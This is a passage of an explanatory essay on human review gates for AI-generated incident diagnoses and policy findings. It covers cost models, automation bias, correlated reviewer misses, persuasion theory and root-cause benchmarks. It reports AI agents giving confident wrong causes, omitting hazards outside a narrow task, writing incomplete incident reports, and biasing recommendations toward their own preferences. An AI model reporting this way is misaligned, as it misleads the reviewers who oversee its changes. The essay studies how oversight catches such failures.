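# Human review before AI-assisted findings change engineering or policy

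## How a finding becomes a change, and where review comes in

Human review of AI-assisted findings means that a person approves an AI system's conclusion before anyone changes a machine, a piece of software or a rule based on it. It has become a practical concern because AI systems now do much of the investigating that engineers and officials used to do. They search the records of a failure, decide on a cause and write up the case for it, and they often propose a remedy.

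Several technology companies already work this way. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a system that Microsoft uses on its cloud databases. The system learned troubleshooting steps from more than 1,300 past incidents. It runs read-only queries and uses the results to work out a remedy. Atlassian, which makes software for developers, has a tool that ranks hypotheses about where a failure started and how it spread, according to InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026). Anthropic uses its Claude models to investigate failures in the systems that test and release its code. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

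Anyone who runs such a system must decide when a person has to approve a finding before it changes anything, and when requiring approval wastes time. They also need to know how a well-written explanation can lead a reviewer to approve something wrong, and which limits a machine should enforce no matter how good the explanation is.

### A booking site fails at night

A hypothetical company sells hotel rooms online. One of its services handles only requests for the price of a room, about 600 a second. A cache (a store of recent answers) answers half of them, and the other 300 go to a database.

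At 02:10 customers start to see errors. An alarm starts an AI agent, a language model that can run queries and use tools on its own, which pulls the error logs, the database's measurements and the list of recent software releases. Requests to the database doubled from 300 to 600 a second in the same minute the errors began, and the database ran out of connections. Nobody had released new code that evening. At 02:22 the agent posts its conclusion that a surge in demand has overwhelmed the database. It supports this with four clear paragraphs and a graph in which two lines rise together, then proposes a one-line configuration change to increase the database from four servers to eight. The engineer on call reads the post, looks at the graph and approves the change. The automated tests pass, the change goes live at 02:31, and by 02:45 the errors have stopped.

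Every number in that post was correct, but demand had not risen. A maintenance job, which will run again next week, had restarted the machines that hold the cache. The cache came back empty, so the 300 questions a second that it used to answer went to the database instead. It then refilled over half an hour, which would have ended the errors with or without new servers. The recovery therefore fit both explanations, but the engineer took it as proof that demand had risen.

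The invented fault is based on a real one. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his work on reliability at Anthropic, Palcuie described a recurring outage in which the company's servers lose a cache and have to redo a great deal of computation. Requests and errors rise together. Each time he asked Claude about it, Claude blamed capacity and advised adding servers. He said new colleagues "will immediately be swayed in this direction". He had corrected Claude six or seven times. A written instruction taught it about this one situation, he said, but it would still mistake correlation for causation in all the others. In another case from the talk, Claude traced a burst of server errors to a fraud involving thousands of newly created accounts, where Palcuie himself would have filed a software bug and moved on.

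One more query, counting the questions arriving from customers, would have settled the matter at the booking site. The count would have doubled under the surge theory and stayed flat under the empty-cache theory. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter written for reliability engineers, treats a suspected cause as a hypothesis and recommends tests of this kind, which rule one group of explanations in and another out. Its worked example includes a similar false lead. A customer's application had slowed down just as one type of database call became more common, and a missing index looked like the reason. Then the engineers noticed that images, which never touched that database, were also slow, which ruled out the missing index.

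### A rule about infusion pumps

In the second invented case, a health regulator holds 400 reports of wrong doses from infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. An official asks an AI system to summarise the reports and pick out staffing factors. According to the summary, which quotes three alarming examples, temporary nurses had set up the pump in 240 of the 400 cases, or 60 per cent. A policy team drafts a rule that only permanent staff may set up pumps. A director reads the summary, finds it persuasive and signs the rule.

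The 60 per cent figure is correct, but temporary nurses also carry out 60 per cent of all pump set-ups in these hospitals, so their share of the errors is what one would expect if they were as careful as everybody else. The new rule removes people from the wards without changing the error rate. Thirty of the reports also mention an alarm that failed to sound. The summary leaves out the alarm failures because the official had asked about staffing.

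*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes that kind of omission, in which a model given a narrow task leaves out a hazard it would otherwise have reported. A reviewer who trusts the summary is unlikely to notice the omission, because nothing in the summary points to it. The director could have checked the 60 per cent by asking for one more figure, but somebody had to go back to the reports to find the silent alarms.

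### Four parts that can fail separately

Both cases contain a finding, an explanation, a proposed change, and an approval that lets the change through. A **finding** is a conclusion that an investigation reaches about what happened, why, or what is true. An **explanation** is the account given to reviewers of why they should believe the finding. When a single well-written post combines all four, a reviewer who is satisfied with one of them easily feels satisfied with the rest.

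The finding at the booking site was wrong, but the explanation cited real measurements, the configuration change did what its author said it would do, and the right person approved it.

An agent's explanation can also be wrong even when its finding is right, because it may not describe how the agent reached the finding. Anthropic's on-call agent keeps a log of incidents it has resolved and reads it at the start of every investigation, so its first hypothesis draws on recent incidents. This design is sensible, but an agent built this way could conclude "empty cache" because last week's entry mentioned one, then justify that conclusion with graphs from the current incident. If the cache really is empty, this does no immediate harm. But the engineer learns to rely on graphs that played no part in the answer, and relying on them will not protect the engineer from a wrong answer when the log is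 out of date.

A proposed change can be bad even when the diagnosis is correct. In an example from the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a program crashes because a value it needs is missing. An agent finds the line, explains the crash correctly, and adds a check that skips the line whenever the value is missing. This stops the crash but doesn't fix whatever is causing the value to go missing.

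A reviewer can also approve one version of a change while a later edit goes live, or sign a summary when the binding text is broader. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers a related problem. One control ties the reviewer's identity to the reviewed information, for instance with a cryptographic checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes), so that nobody can alter the information unnoticed between review and release. The checksum proves that the reviewer approved this exact file, but not that the reviewer understood it.

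### What makes a review a gate

A **review gate** is a point that a proposed change cannot pass until a named person or check approves it. An organisation has one if a proposed change doesn't go ahead when nobody looks at it. NIST has such a control for its highest security level. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the wording, which requires an automated mechanism to notify the approvers, highlight overdue proposals, and "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received".

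Much of what organisations call review would fail that test. If the booking company had invited the engineer's comments but released the change at 02:31 regardless, the engineer would only have been giving advice. With sampling, a person inspects some of the changes, say one in twenty, and the rest go live unseen. This is a good way to estimate how often the agent is wrong, but it doesn't stop a bad change that falls outside the sample. An audit happens after the change is live. NIST has organisations keep records so that they can investigate incidents later, and an audit at the booking site might well have uncovered the maintenance job. The company could then have switched off four servers and lost only a little money, but an audit can't give the hospitals back three months of short-staffed nights.

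Human review can come at different points in automated repair. Darin Pope, a host of the DevOps Paradox podcast, describes five levels of automation: alert a human, restart or roll back on a known pattern, hand over a probable cause, propose a code fix that a human approves, and fix and release with no human involved. He doubts that anyone will reach the last level in the next few years. His guest Nawaz Dhandala, who founded the software company OneUptime, would hand the on-call pager to an agent today, which he would not have done six months earlier, but a person would still review and merge the fix. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a pipeline that automates the step from diagnosis to repair. One agent's finished mitigation plan automatically becomes the instruction for a second, code-writing agent, which runs non-interactively with permission to write files and execute commands.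 The hand-off doesn't pause for a person, so any human review has to happen before or after it.

A gate also takes time, and delays do more harm during an outage. Google tells its engineers to get the system working first and look for the root cause afterwards. By that standard, the engineer at the booking site acted reasonably in approving extra servers at 02:25, because they made sense as a stopgap whichever theory was true. The mistake was letting the same approval close the case, which put "demand surge" in the company's records as the cause.

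Such records change later decisions even when no code changes. Anthropic's agent adds entries to its log automatically, while people decide which recurring patterns to add to its standing instructions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an agent's wrong judgment may become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning rather than remain a single bad answer. Palcuie has seen something similar with incident reports. Claude's drafts are readable and convincing but tell only about 80 per cent of the story, and when they circulate unvetted, the company loses track of what actually happened. His team now has Claude insert a to-do wherever it is unsure, and people must resolve every one before a report becomes official. The finding is therefore reviewed even when nobody has proposed a change. However, this review catches only the doubts that Claude flags,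 and in the cache outages Claude gave the wrong cause without hesitating.

### Limits that no argument can lift

A **machine-enforced control** is a limit that software or hardware applies automatically, and persuading a reviewer cannot lift it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an example from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. An agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm fired. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and typed one sentence to choose what to do. The agent had investigated the company's cloud accounts with read-only access, so even if its diagnosis had been convincing but wrong, it could not have used that access to change anything in them.

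A gate and a machine-enforced control often work together. Software can block a change until someone approves it, but the approver can still be talked into approving. A cap doesn't depend on an approver's judgment. If the booking company's release system rejects any configuration change that adds more than one server at a time, the limit holds even when the agent and the engineer both want to add more and the graph supports them. It would also hold on a night when demand really had doubled and the extra servers were needed. Fewer controls of this kind are possible in policy. Publishing software can require a second signature before a rule takes effect, but it can't measure whether the rule about temporary nurses makes sense.

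### Automation bias

Both the engineer and the director could have checked, but neither did. Psychologists call the underlying tendency to favour automated advice and discount evidence against it **automation bias**. The idea came out of aviation research in the 1990s, when cockpit computers had begun to plan routes and diagnose malfunctions as well as fly the aircraft. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and reported that even very experienced decision makers did it.

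The bias produces two kinds of mistake. An **error of commission** is acting on wrong automated advice, as the engineer did in accepting the surge theory. An **error of omission** is missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as with the thirty silent alarms. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, separates two possible routes to an error of commission: people may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it but give it less weight than the machine's advice. A gate that prompts an engineer to open the customer-traffic graph could help one who would not otherwise have looked, but it does much less for one who sees the flat line and believes the agent anyway.

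The engineer's problem is harder than the pilots'. In Skitka's laboratory version of the cockpit, the aid gave short prompts and directives, and participants knew that the gauges beside it were always accurate. An engineer at 02:25 has no such gauge, and receives an argument along with the directive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the public, points out that AI errors are now often plausible but false output rather than obvious failures that would put people on their guard.

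People can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that human-factors researchers call this disuse, and that false alarms often cause it. An engineer who has seen an agent wrongly attribute problems to a capacity shortage six times may well dismiss the seventh such report, even when increased customer traffic really has caused one.

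## When a mandatory review is worth its cost in theory

A review gate imposes a cost on every proposal but helps only with the few that would have done harm. To work out when it is worthwhile, let p be the chance that a proposal is harmful and L the loss if a harmful proposal goes through. The reviewer's **catch rate**, r, is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops. Each review costs c. Reviewers also make **false rejections**, stopping a fraction f of sound proposals, each of which would have been worth B.

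Without a gate, the average proposal is worth (1 − p)·B − p·L. With a gate, the company gives up the sound changes that the reviewer wrongly stops, escapes a share r of the harm and pays for the review, so the average becomes (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − r)·L − c. The gate pays when it raises the average, which simplifies to:

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the reviewer's time plus the good changes wrongly rejected. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but without a term for false rejections.

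Suppose a company receives 1,000 AI-written proposals a month. Five are harmful, and each of those would cost $200,000 if adopted. Reviewing a proposal takes $150 of an engineer's time, and the engineer wrongly stops 5 per cent of the sound proposals, which are worth $1,000 each. Review therefore costs $150,000 in time and $49,750 in lost changes, or $199,750 in total. The harmful proposals would have cost $1 million, so the engineer has to catch about 20 per cent of them for the company to break even. On average, the company comes out $400,250 ahead if the engineer catches 60 per cent, and loses $59,750 if the engineer catches 14 per cent.

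The company can also reject the proposals outright. Without review, each proposal brings an average of $995 in benefit from sound changes and $1,000 in harm, a net loss of $5. If the only available reviewer catches 14 per cent of mistakes, rejecting the proposals is the best choice until the company finds a better reviewer or reduces the harm mistakes cause.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar comparison, measured in time. Checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and an escaped error wastes 10 hours, so a full check saves time on average once more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error. The study gave these figures to an AI reviewer in 540 separate sessions. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose. At 5 per cent, where the expected time is almost the same with or without a check, it checked every line in 54 per cent of sessions.

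Human reviewers seldom know the error rate, and they rarely bear the consequences of an error. A mistake that costs the company $200,000 may lead to just one awkward meeting for the engineer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is a rational choice even for someone who means to be careful.

### What makes a mistake expensive

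L depends on how much damage a bad change does per hour, how long it takes somebody to notice and undo it, and how many systems or people it reaches. L also includes any damage that nobody can undo.

At the booking site, suppose the four extra servers cost $100 a day and somebody switches them off after three days, so L is $300. Even if one in three such proposals were wrong, a perfect reviewer would save only $100 per proposal on average, and each review would cost $150 in time. Now suppose the same agent proposes deleting old booking records to free up space. The agent is no more likely to be wrong, but nobody can undo the deletion, so L is much larger and the review is worth well over what it costs.

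The infusion-pump rule is reversible in principle, since the director can withdraw it in an afternoon. But the wards are short of staff every night until somebody connects the shortage to the rule, and a national rule would cause the same shortage in every hospital at once. A reversible change can therefore do as much harm as an irreversible one when it affects many places and its effects are discovered slowly.

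Errors can also spread by affecting later decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent that takes a share a of its actions without review. A review costs c, and an unreviewed action does expected harm h, which is multiplied by 1 + βa because unreviewed errors build on one another. The average cost of an action is then (1 − a)·c + a·h·(1 + βa). If errors don't spread (β = 0), the company should review every action when h exceeds c and none otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the book's example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the agent should take 78 per cent of its actions without review. The model overstates the value of review because it counts only the review cost of a reviewed action, which in effect assumes that reviewers never miss anything.

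Waiting for a reviewer also costs money. If an outage loses the booking site $500 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, the delay costs $5,000 for every sound fix. In the worked example, review would then cost more than $5,000 per proposal and prevent at most $1,000 of expected harm, so it would lose money even with a perfect reviewer. This is the reasoning behind Google's advice to get the system working first, and it supports letting an agent apply reversible stopgaps during an outage while a person reviews any change that will remain afterward.

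*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar division. Automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or outside the organisation, and those in which the system has low confidence. **Risk tiering** means sorting proposals by likely harm and matching the amount of review to that harm.

### Why reviewing everything can weaken the review

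The condition treats r as fixed, but a reviewer's catch rate can fall as the number of proposals grows. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer of 125 agent actions who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. In the simulation, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer saw only the riskiest-looking 64 per cent. The 42 per cent includes dangerous actions that never reached the reviewer. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows from that assumption.

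There is better evidence that people miss what they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage, making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. Searchers can still tell targets from harmless objects about as well as when targets are common, but they want more evidence before they report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the effect to drifting attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. Reading a diagnosis is a different task from scanning an X-ray image, so the size of the effect may not be the same. But a reviewer in the worked example would see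 only one harmful proposal in every 200, and adding safe proposals to the review would make harmful ones rarer still.

A heavy workload can reduce scrutiny even when reviewers stay attentive. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that must divide its time between reviewing drafts and every other task in the queue. An hour spent on one draft delays all the others, so it makes sense to check only drafts whose chance of error exceeds a threshold. That threshold equals the loss from delay divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss from an escaped error. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from 10.6 to 32.9 per cent. The team then passes drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error without reading them, at a time when faulty drafts are more common.

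Tiering can help with all of this if it sorts proposals by risk reasonably well. Suppose the company sends its reviewer only the 200 riskiest proposals, and these include four of the five harmful ones. At a 60 per cent catch rate, the company gains about $440,000 from the gate, more than it gained by reviewing all 1,000 at the same rate. If reading all 1,000 would have tired the reviewer enough to lower the catch rate to 14 per cent, tiering improves the result by about $500,000 a month. But if the sorting is no better than chance, the 200 proposals include one harmful one on average, and the gain falls to about $80,000.

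### Adding another check

A company unhappy with a 60 per cent catch rate may add another reviewer. If r1 is the first reviewer's catch rate, and r2' is the share that the second reviewer catches of what the first one missed, the two together catch

r1 + (1 − r1)·r2'

r2' tends to be lower than the second reviewer's ordinary catch rate, because the harmful proposals that the first reviewer misses tend to be the hard ones. Suppose half of all harmful proposals are easy, and any reviewer stops 90 per cent of them, while half are hard, and any reviewer stops 30 per cent. Each reviewer then catches 60 per cent overall. Of 100 harmful proposals, the first reviewer misses 40, of which 35 are hard, and the second catches 15 of those 40. The pair therefore catches 75 per cent, even though neither reviewer has seen the other's verdict. Using the ordinary rate of 60 per cent for r2' would give 84 per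 cent.

Two checks have **correlated misses** when they tend to fail on the same cases. In the worked example, this correlation determines whether a second reviewer is worth paying for. After the first review, $400,000 of expected harm remains. A second reviewer at the same price, who sees only what the first one passed, costs about $189,000 in time and false rejections and so must catch 47 per cent of the remaining harm to break even. Catching 60 per cent would gain about $51,000, while catching 37.5 per cent, the figure when half the cases are hard, would lose about $39,000. An automated check that costs almost nothing to run and makes no more false rejections than the reviewer would need to catch only 12 per cent.

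Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give the general formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two checkers miss shares m1 and m2 of the false claims they review, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2)). With miss rates of 10 and 5 per cent, shared misses come to 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent, and 5 per cent if the weaker checker also misses everything the stronger one misses. The researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 language models and read the models' verdicts from their internal activations as well as from their text. With one such method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared misses fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, the rate rose slightly. Buying the second checker from a different vendor therefore does little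 to reduce shared misses.

Errors can be much more correlated than that. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents triaged the same 82,332 cases, and each was wrong about a fifth of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8 per cent of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4 per cent. When the first agent was wrong, the second was right only about 31 per cent of the time.

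Pairing a person with a machine doesn't remove the problem either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. It proposes that hospitals audit clinicians and AI on the same cases to measure the overlap. Without such an audit, a hospital knows r1 and r2 but has to guess r2'.

A more promising fix is to give the second check information that the first one lacked. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer from another company makes partly independent errors but, without a specification, still compares code with code and cannot tell what the code was meant to do. At the booking site, a second engineer reading the same post without the count of customer requests would probably have approved it too.

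### What an explanation can convey

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on what they are given to read. Economists have studied for decades how much a reader can learn from an author who wants a particular decision, and three of their models fit mandatory review well. In the first, the author can say anything. In the second, the author chooses which investigation to run, and in the third, the author can withhold some of the evidence.

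In the first case the sender can send any message without penalty and the reader can't verify it, which economists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a better-informed sender will then reveal only a rough range, and that under certain conditions the reader learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer. Suppose a system needs between 0 and 100 extra servers, every number is equally likely, and only the agent knows the right one. The agent's training penalizes outages so heavily that it prefers ten more servers than the company does, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred number. The company can't trust an exact figure, because the agent would do better by adding ten to it. But it can believe "under 30" or "over 30", and will buy 15 or 65 servers accordingly. If the true need is exactly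 30, the agent prefers 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the agent wanted 25 extra servers instead of ten, no message would carry any information. If it wanted only one extra, the messages could distinguish seven ranges. Better writing wouldn't make the messages more informative, because the agent can write an equally good paragraph for either one.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, consider an author who must report results honestly but chooses what to investigate. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would convict 30 defendants in 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants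 and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An implicated defendant is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts 60 in 100, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The judge decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same number as by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

The same thing can happen at a review gate. In the worked example, an unreviewed proposal loses $5 on average, so a rational reviewer who knew nothing else would reject it. If the author chooses a safety test that every sound proposal passes and that exposes only one harmful proposal in a hundred, a proposal that passes gains about $5 on average. The reviewer should then approve every proposal that passes, including 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Every test report would be truthful, as was the graph at the booking site, which would have looked the same under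 either theory. Review is more useful when the reviewer chooses the test, or at least asks how the result would have looked if the finding were wrong.

In the third model, the author can hide evidence but can't falsify it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes it is bad, and the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything. Even a salesman with mediocre data has to show it, since the buyer would otherwise assume it was worse.

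The result changes when the buyer can take in only a few facts. Milgrom shows that the salesman can then report just the most favourable ones. If an agent has run twelve checks and the reviewer has time for three, the reviewer may see only the best three. A buyer who follows Milgrom's reasoning isn't fooled, because they assume every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. But a reviewer who sees three good results without knowing about the other nine checks can't make that correction. A complete log of the agent's queries is therefore useful even if the reviewer opens only a few of them.

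An explanation informs a reviewer to the extent that the reviewer can check it or shares the author's interests. Shared interests are less reliable than checking. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce how much the sender communicates. An author who shares the reviewer's interests can also be mistaken. Claude misdiagnosed Palcuie's cache outages, for example, though nothing suggests that it stood to gain from extra servers. A reviewer who can run the decisive query is protected against both the author's bias and the author's mistakes.

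All three models also assume that readers reason flawlessly about the author's motives, so the models probably understate how much a persuasive explanation can sway a tired engineer. Later sections discuss experiments on this question.

### Unknown numbers and missing benefits

In practice, hardly anyone knows p or L, and a clean record helps less than one would expect in estimating p. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error before it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. For the 0.5 per cent in the worked example, the same calculation gives about 600 cases. After 100 harmless changes, the true rate could still be almost 3 per cent. Changes are also rarely independent, since an agent that misreads one empty cache will misread the next. L is no easier to estimate, because one rare disaster can outweigh hundreds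 of ordinary mistakes.

The condition can still be used to find how large p, the share of proposals that are harmful, must be for mandatory review to be worthwhile. With a reviewer who catches 60 per cent and the other figures as before, review is worthwhile if more than about one proposal in 600 is harmful. With a reviewer who catches 14 per cent, the threshold rises to one in 140. People who could never agree on a value for p may well agree on whether it is above or below one in 600, or at least know that this is what they disagree about.

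The catch rate is easier to measure than p or L, because a company can plant known errors among the proposals and count how many its reviewers stop, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Planners tend to assume a value for it, however. *READY or Not* (2026), an analysis of AI agents in business, recalculated its results under different assumptions about how often human review succeeds, and found that those assumptions, rather than the agents' ability, determined how much of the reliability range was reachable. Some software companies have begun to measure how much their reviewers catch, and a later section gives their figures.

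A mandatory review also makes a named person answerable for each decision, and a regulator or a patient's family may care about that more than about the average loss. One can add this benefit to the left side of the condition as a value per review. In the worked example, accountability would have to be worth about $60 per proposal to justify the reviewer who catches 14 per cent. That is trivial for a rule that governs every infusion pump in a country, but for a thousand configuration changes a month it comes to about $60,000, and the company could record who is responsible for the agent for far less. It also makes little sense to hold an approver responsible for a fault they had neither the time nor the evidence to find.

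Reviewing also keeps people in practice. An engineer who never diagnoses an outage will be a poor judge of the agent's diagnoses, so r may fall over the years in a company that reviews too little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly for this reason. The need for practice is a good argument for keeping some human work, but a weak one for reviewing everything. Engineers who diagnose one incident in twenty from scratch, before they see the agent's answer, probably learn more from it than from approving the other nineteen.

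## Tests of how often AI investigations are right

A review gate is worthwhile only if enough of the proposals that reach it are wrong, and few companies know how often their agents are wrong. Researchers estimate error rates with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Many relevant benchmarks cover **root-cause analysis**, the investigation of why a system failed.

### Naming the component that failed

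Researchers who build a benchmark for AI investigations need failures whose cause they already know. They often break one part of a working application on purpose and record how every part behaves before and after. The AI agent then has to work out from the recordings which part they broke.

OpenRCA, an early benchmark from 2025, contains 335 failures and 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces (records of the calls that services make to one another). The agent gets a half-hour window and must name one or two root causes, giving the component, the reason and the time the fault began. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model at first solved about 11 per cent of the cases. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), OpenRCA's own agent often left files unopened and tended to pick the first anomaly it found.

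*ITBench-AA* (2026) describes a test that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, built with IBM. The test has 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. An AI agent can run commands on a snapshot of the alerts, logs and system layout for up to 100 turns. In one published example, users cannot reach an application's front end because a network rule blocks its ports.

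Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* gives zero to any answer that leaves out a true cause of an incident. An answer that includes every cause scores the share of its named components that really are causes. If an incident has two causes, an agent that names only one scores zero, and an agent that names both plus one component that wasn't a cause scores 67 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch in May 2026 with 47 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol led by late November with 56.2 per cent. Longer investigations did no better. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30 per cent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 per cent, partly because models that kept investigating tended to list symptoms as causes.

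Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, report much higher scores on 90 cases from eight public datasets. Their best run used GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was right in 88.9 per cent of cases, and each case cost 26 cents and took under five minutes. Both the cases and the scoring differ from those in ITBench-AA. An answer counts as right if the first component it lists is a root cause, even if components further down the list are wrong.

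Measured success rates depend heavily on the scoring standard. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied three standards to the same 11 models and 500 failures. On average, the models named at least one correct service in 76.0 per cent of cases, also traced a verified path from that service to the symptom in 61.5 per cent, and named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7 per cent. The first figure is enough for an engineer who wants a place to start looking, but a company whose software will automatically restart every component the agent names should use the last.

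The cost condition requires the share of proposals that are harmful, which none of these figures gives. A wrong finding can lead to only a minor mistake, while a correct one can still lead to a bad repair.

One of Bi and colleagues' cases shows how an agent can identify the wrong component as the cause of a failure. A shop's inventory service stops receiving calls. It logs no errors, because nothing reaches it, but the shopping-cart service logs hundreds of refused connections. Agents that could choose their own queries read the cart's logs, found that it couldn't reach inventory, and correctly identified inventory as the cause. An agent with a built-in procedure that didn't include reading logs picked the cart. A statistical method that looks for rising numbers ranked inventory's request count second to last out of 373 measurements, because the count had fallen.

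Across three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups that left the investigation to the model were right in 65 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 53 per cent for five published agents with more built-in procedure. Bi and colleagues did not test whether removing the procedure from any of those agents improved it, so something else may explain part of the gap.

The same agent can also give different answers to the same incident. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 62, 69 and 76 per cent in three runs with Codex, and got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was 7 to 8 per cent. Luna costs under a cent per case, so running the agent twice is a cheap way to find out that an answer is unreliable. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since Luna got around 15 per cent of the cases wrong in all three.

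### Right answers without the evidence

In OpenRCA 2.0, the gap between 76.0 and 61.5 per cent means that about one in five correct diagnoses lacked a verified path to the symptom. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) found a similar share in *DataTrace* using a different method. They planted faults in 83 data systems and recorded which items each agent opened. In one case, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name the correct table. One looks at the rates and follows them through the payments to the dashboard, while the other guesses after reading only the dashboard figure and a log.

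Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer unsupported if the agent opened fewer than half the items on the path from fault to symptom. Seven commercial models found the right cause 48 per cent of the time on average, and 18 per cent of their correct answers were unsupported. The measure is rough, because an agent may open a table without using its contents, or reach the answer by a valid route that the researchers did not list. But a reviewer can still check the agent's log to see whether it ever opened the item it blames.

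An agent that identifies the cause of a fault more often doesn't necessarily explain better how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 investigations with hand-checked maps of how each fault had spread between services. With one agent, replacing Qwen 3.5 Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the share of correct answers from 79.2 to 90.0 per cent. In the runs with correct answers, the score for the links between services, where 1 is a perfect map, was almost the same for both models (0.66 and 0.67).

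Lu and colleagues also examined that agent's 154 failed runs. In 54 per cent of Sonnet's failures and 68 per cent of Qwen's, the agent claimed without checking that a fault had spread from one service to another. In 52 per cent of Qwen's failures, the agent did not compare the incident with the healthy period before it. In about a third or more of each model's failures, the agent relied too heavily on the most prominent signal and blamed a service that was affected by the fault but had not caused it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 common reasoning failures and reports that some of them predict whether the final answer is right.

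People or software can use such lists as checklists. When Lu and colleagues added automated checks for the failures they had catalogued, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and benchmark.

### Clean cases and wrong labels

Benchmarks use selected failures rather than a random sample of real incidents. Bi and colleagues screened 542 published cases and kept 348. They rejected 69 because the supposedly healthy period already contained problems, and 56 because neither an AI judge nor an automatic check could find any trace of the fault in the data. An agent that fails a case with no trace of the fault may have had nothing to find, so scores on unscreened datasets can be too low.

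Screening can also make a test easier than a real investigation. Bi and colleagues dropped cases with several faults at once, but in real outages a maintenance job, a traffic peak and an old misconfiguration can overlap. The agent in the test also knows that something has failed and roughly when. Earlier audits cited by Bi and colleagues found that simple rules, or guesses made without any of the recordings, could score well on some public datasets.

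All these scores go out of date quickly. The top score on ITBench-AA rose by nine points in six months, and Bi and colleagues left out some of the strongest models of 2026 because they could not afford to run them. Instead of relying on these scores, a company would do better to replay 50 of its own closed incidents with its current agent, leaving out any whose official cause came from an earlier version of that agent.

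### Checks that models skip unless someone asks

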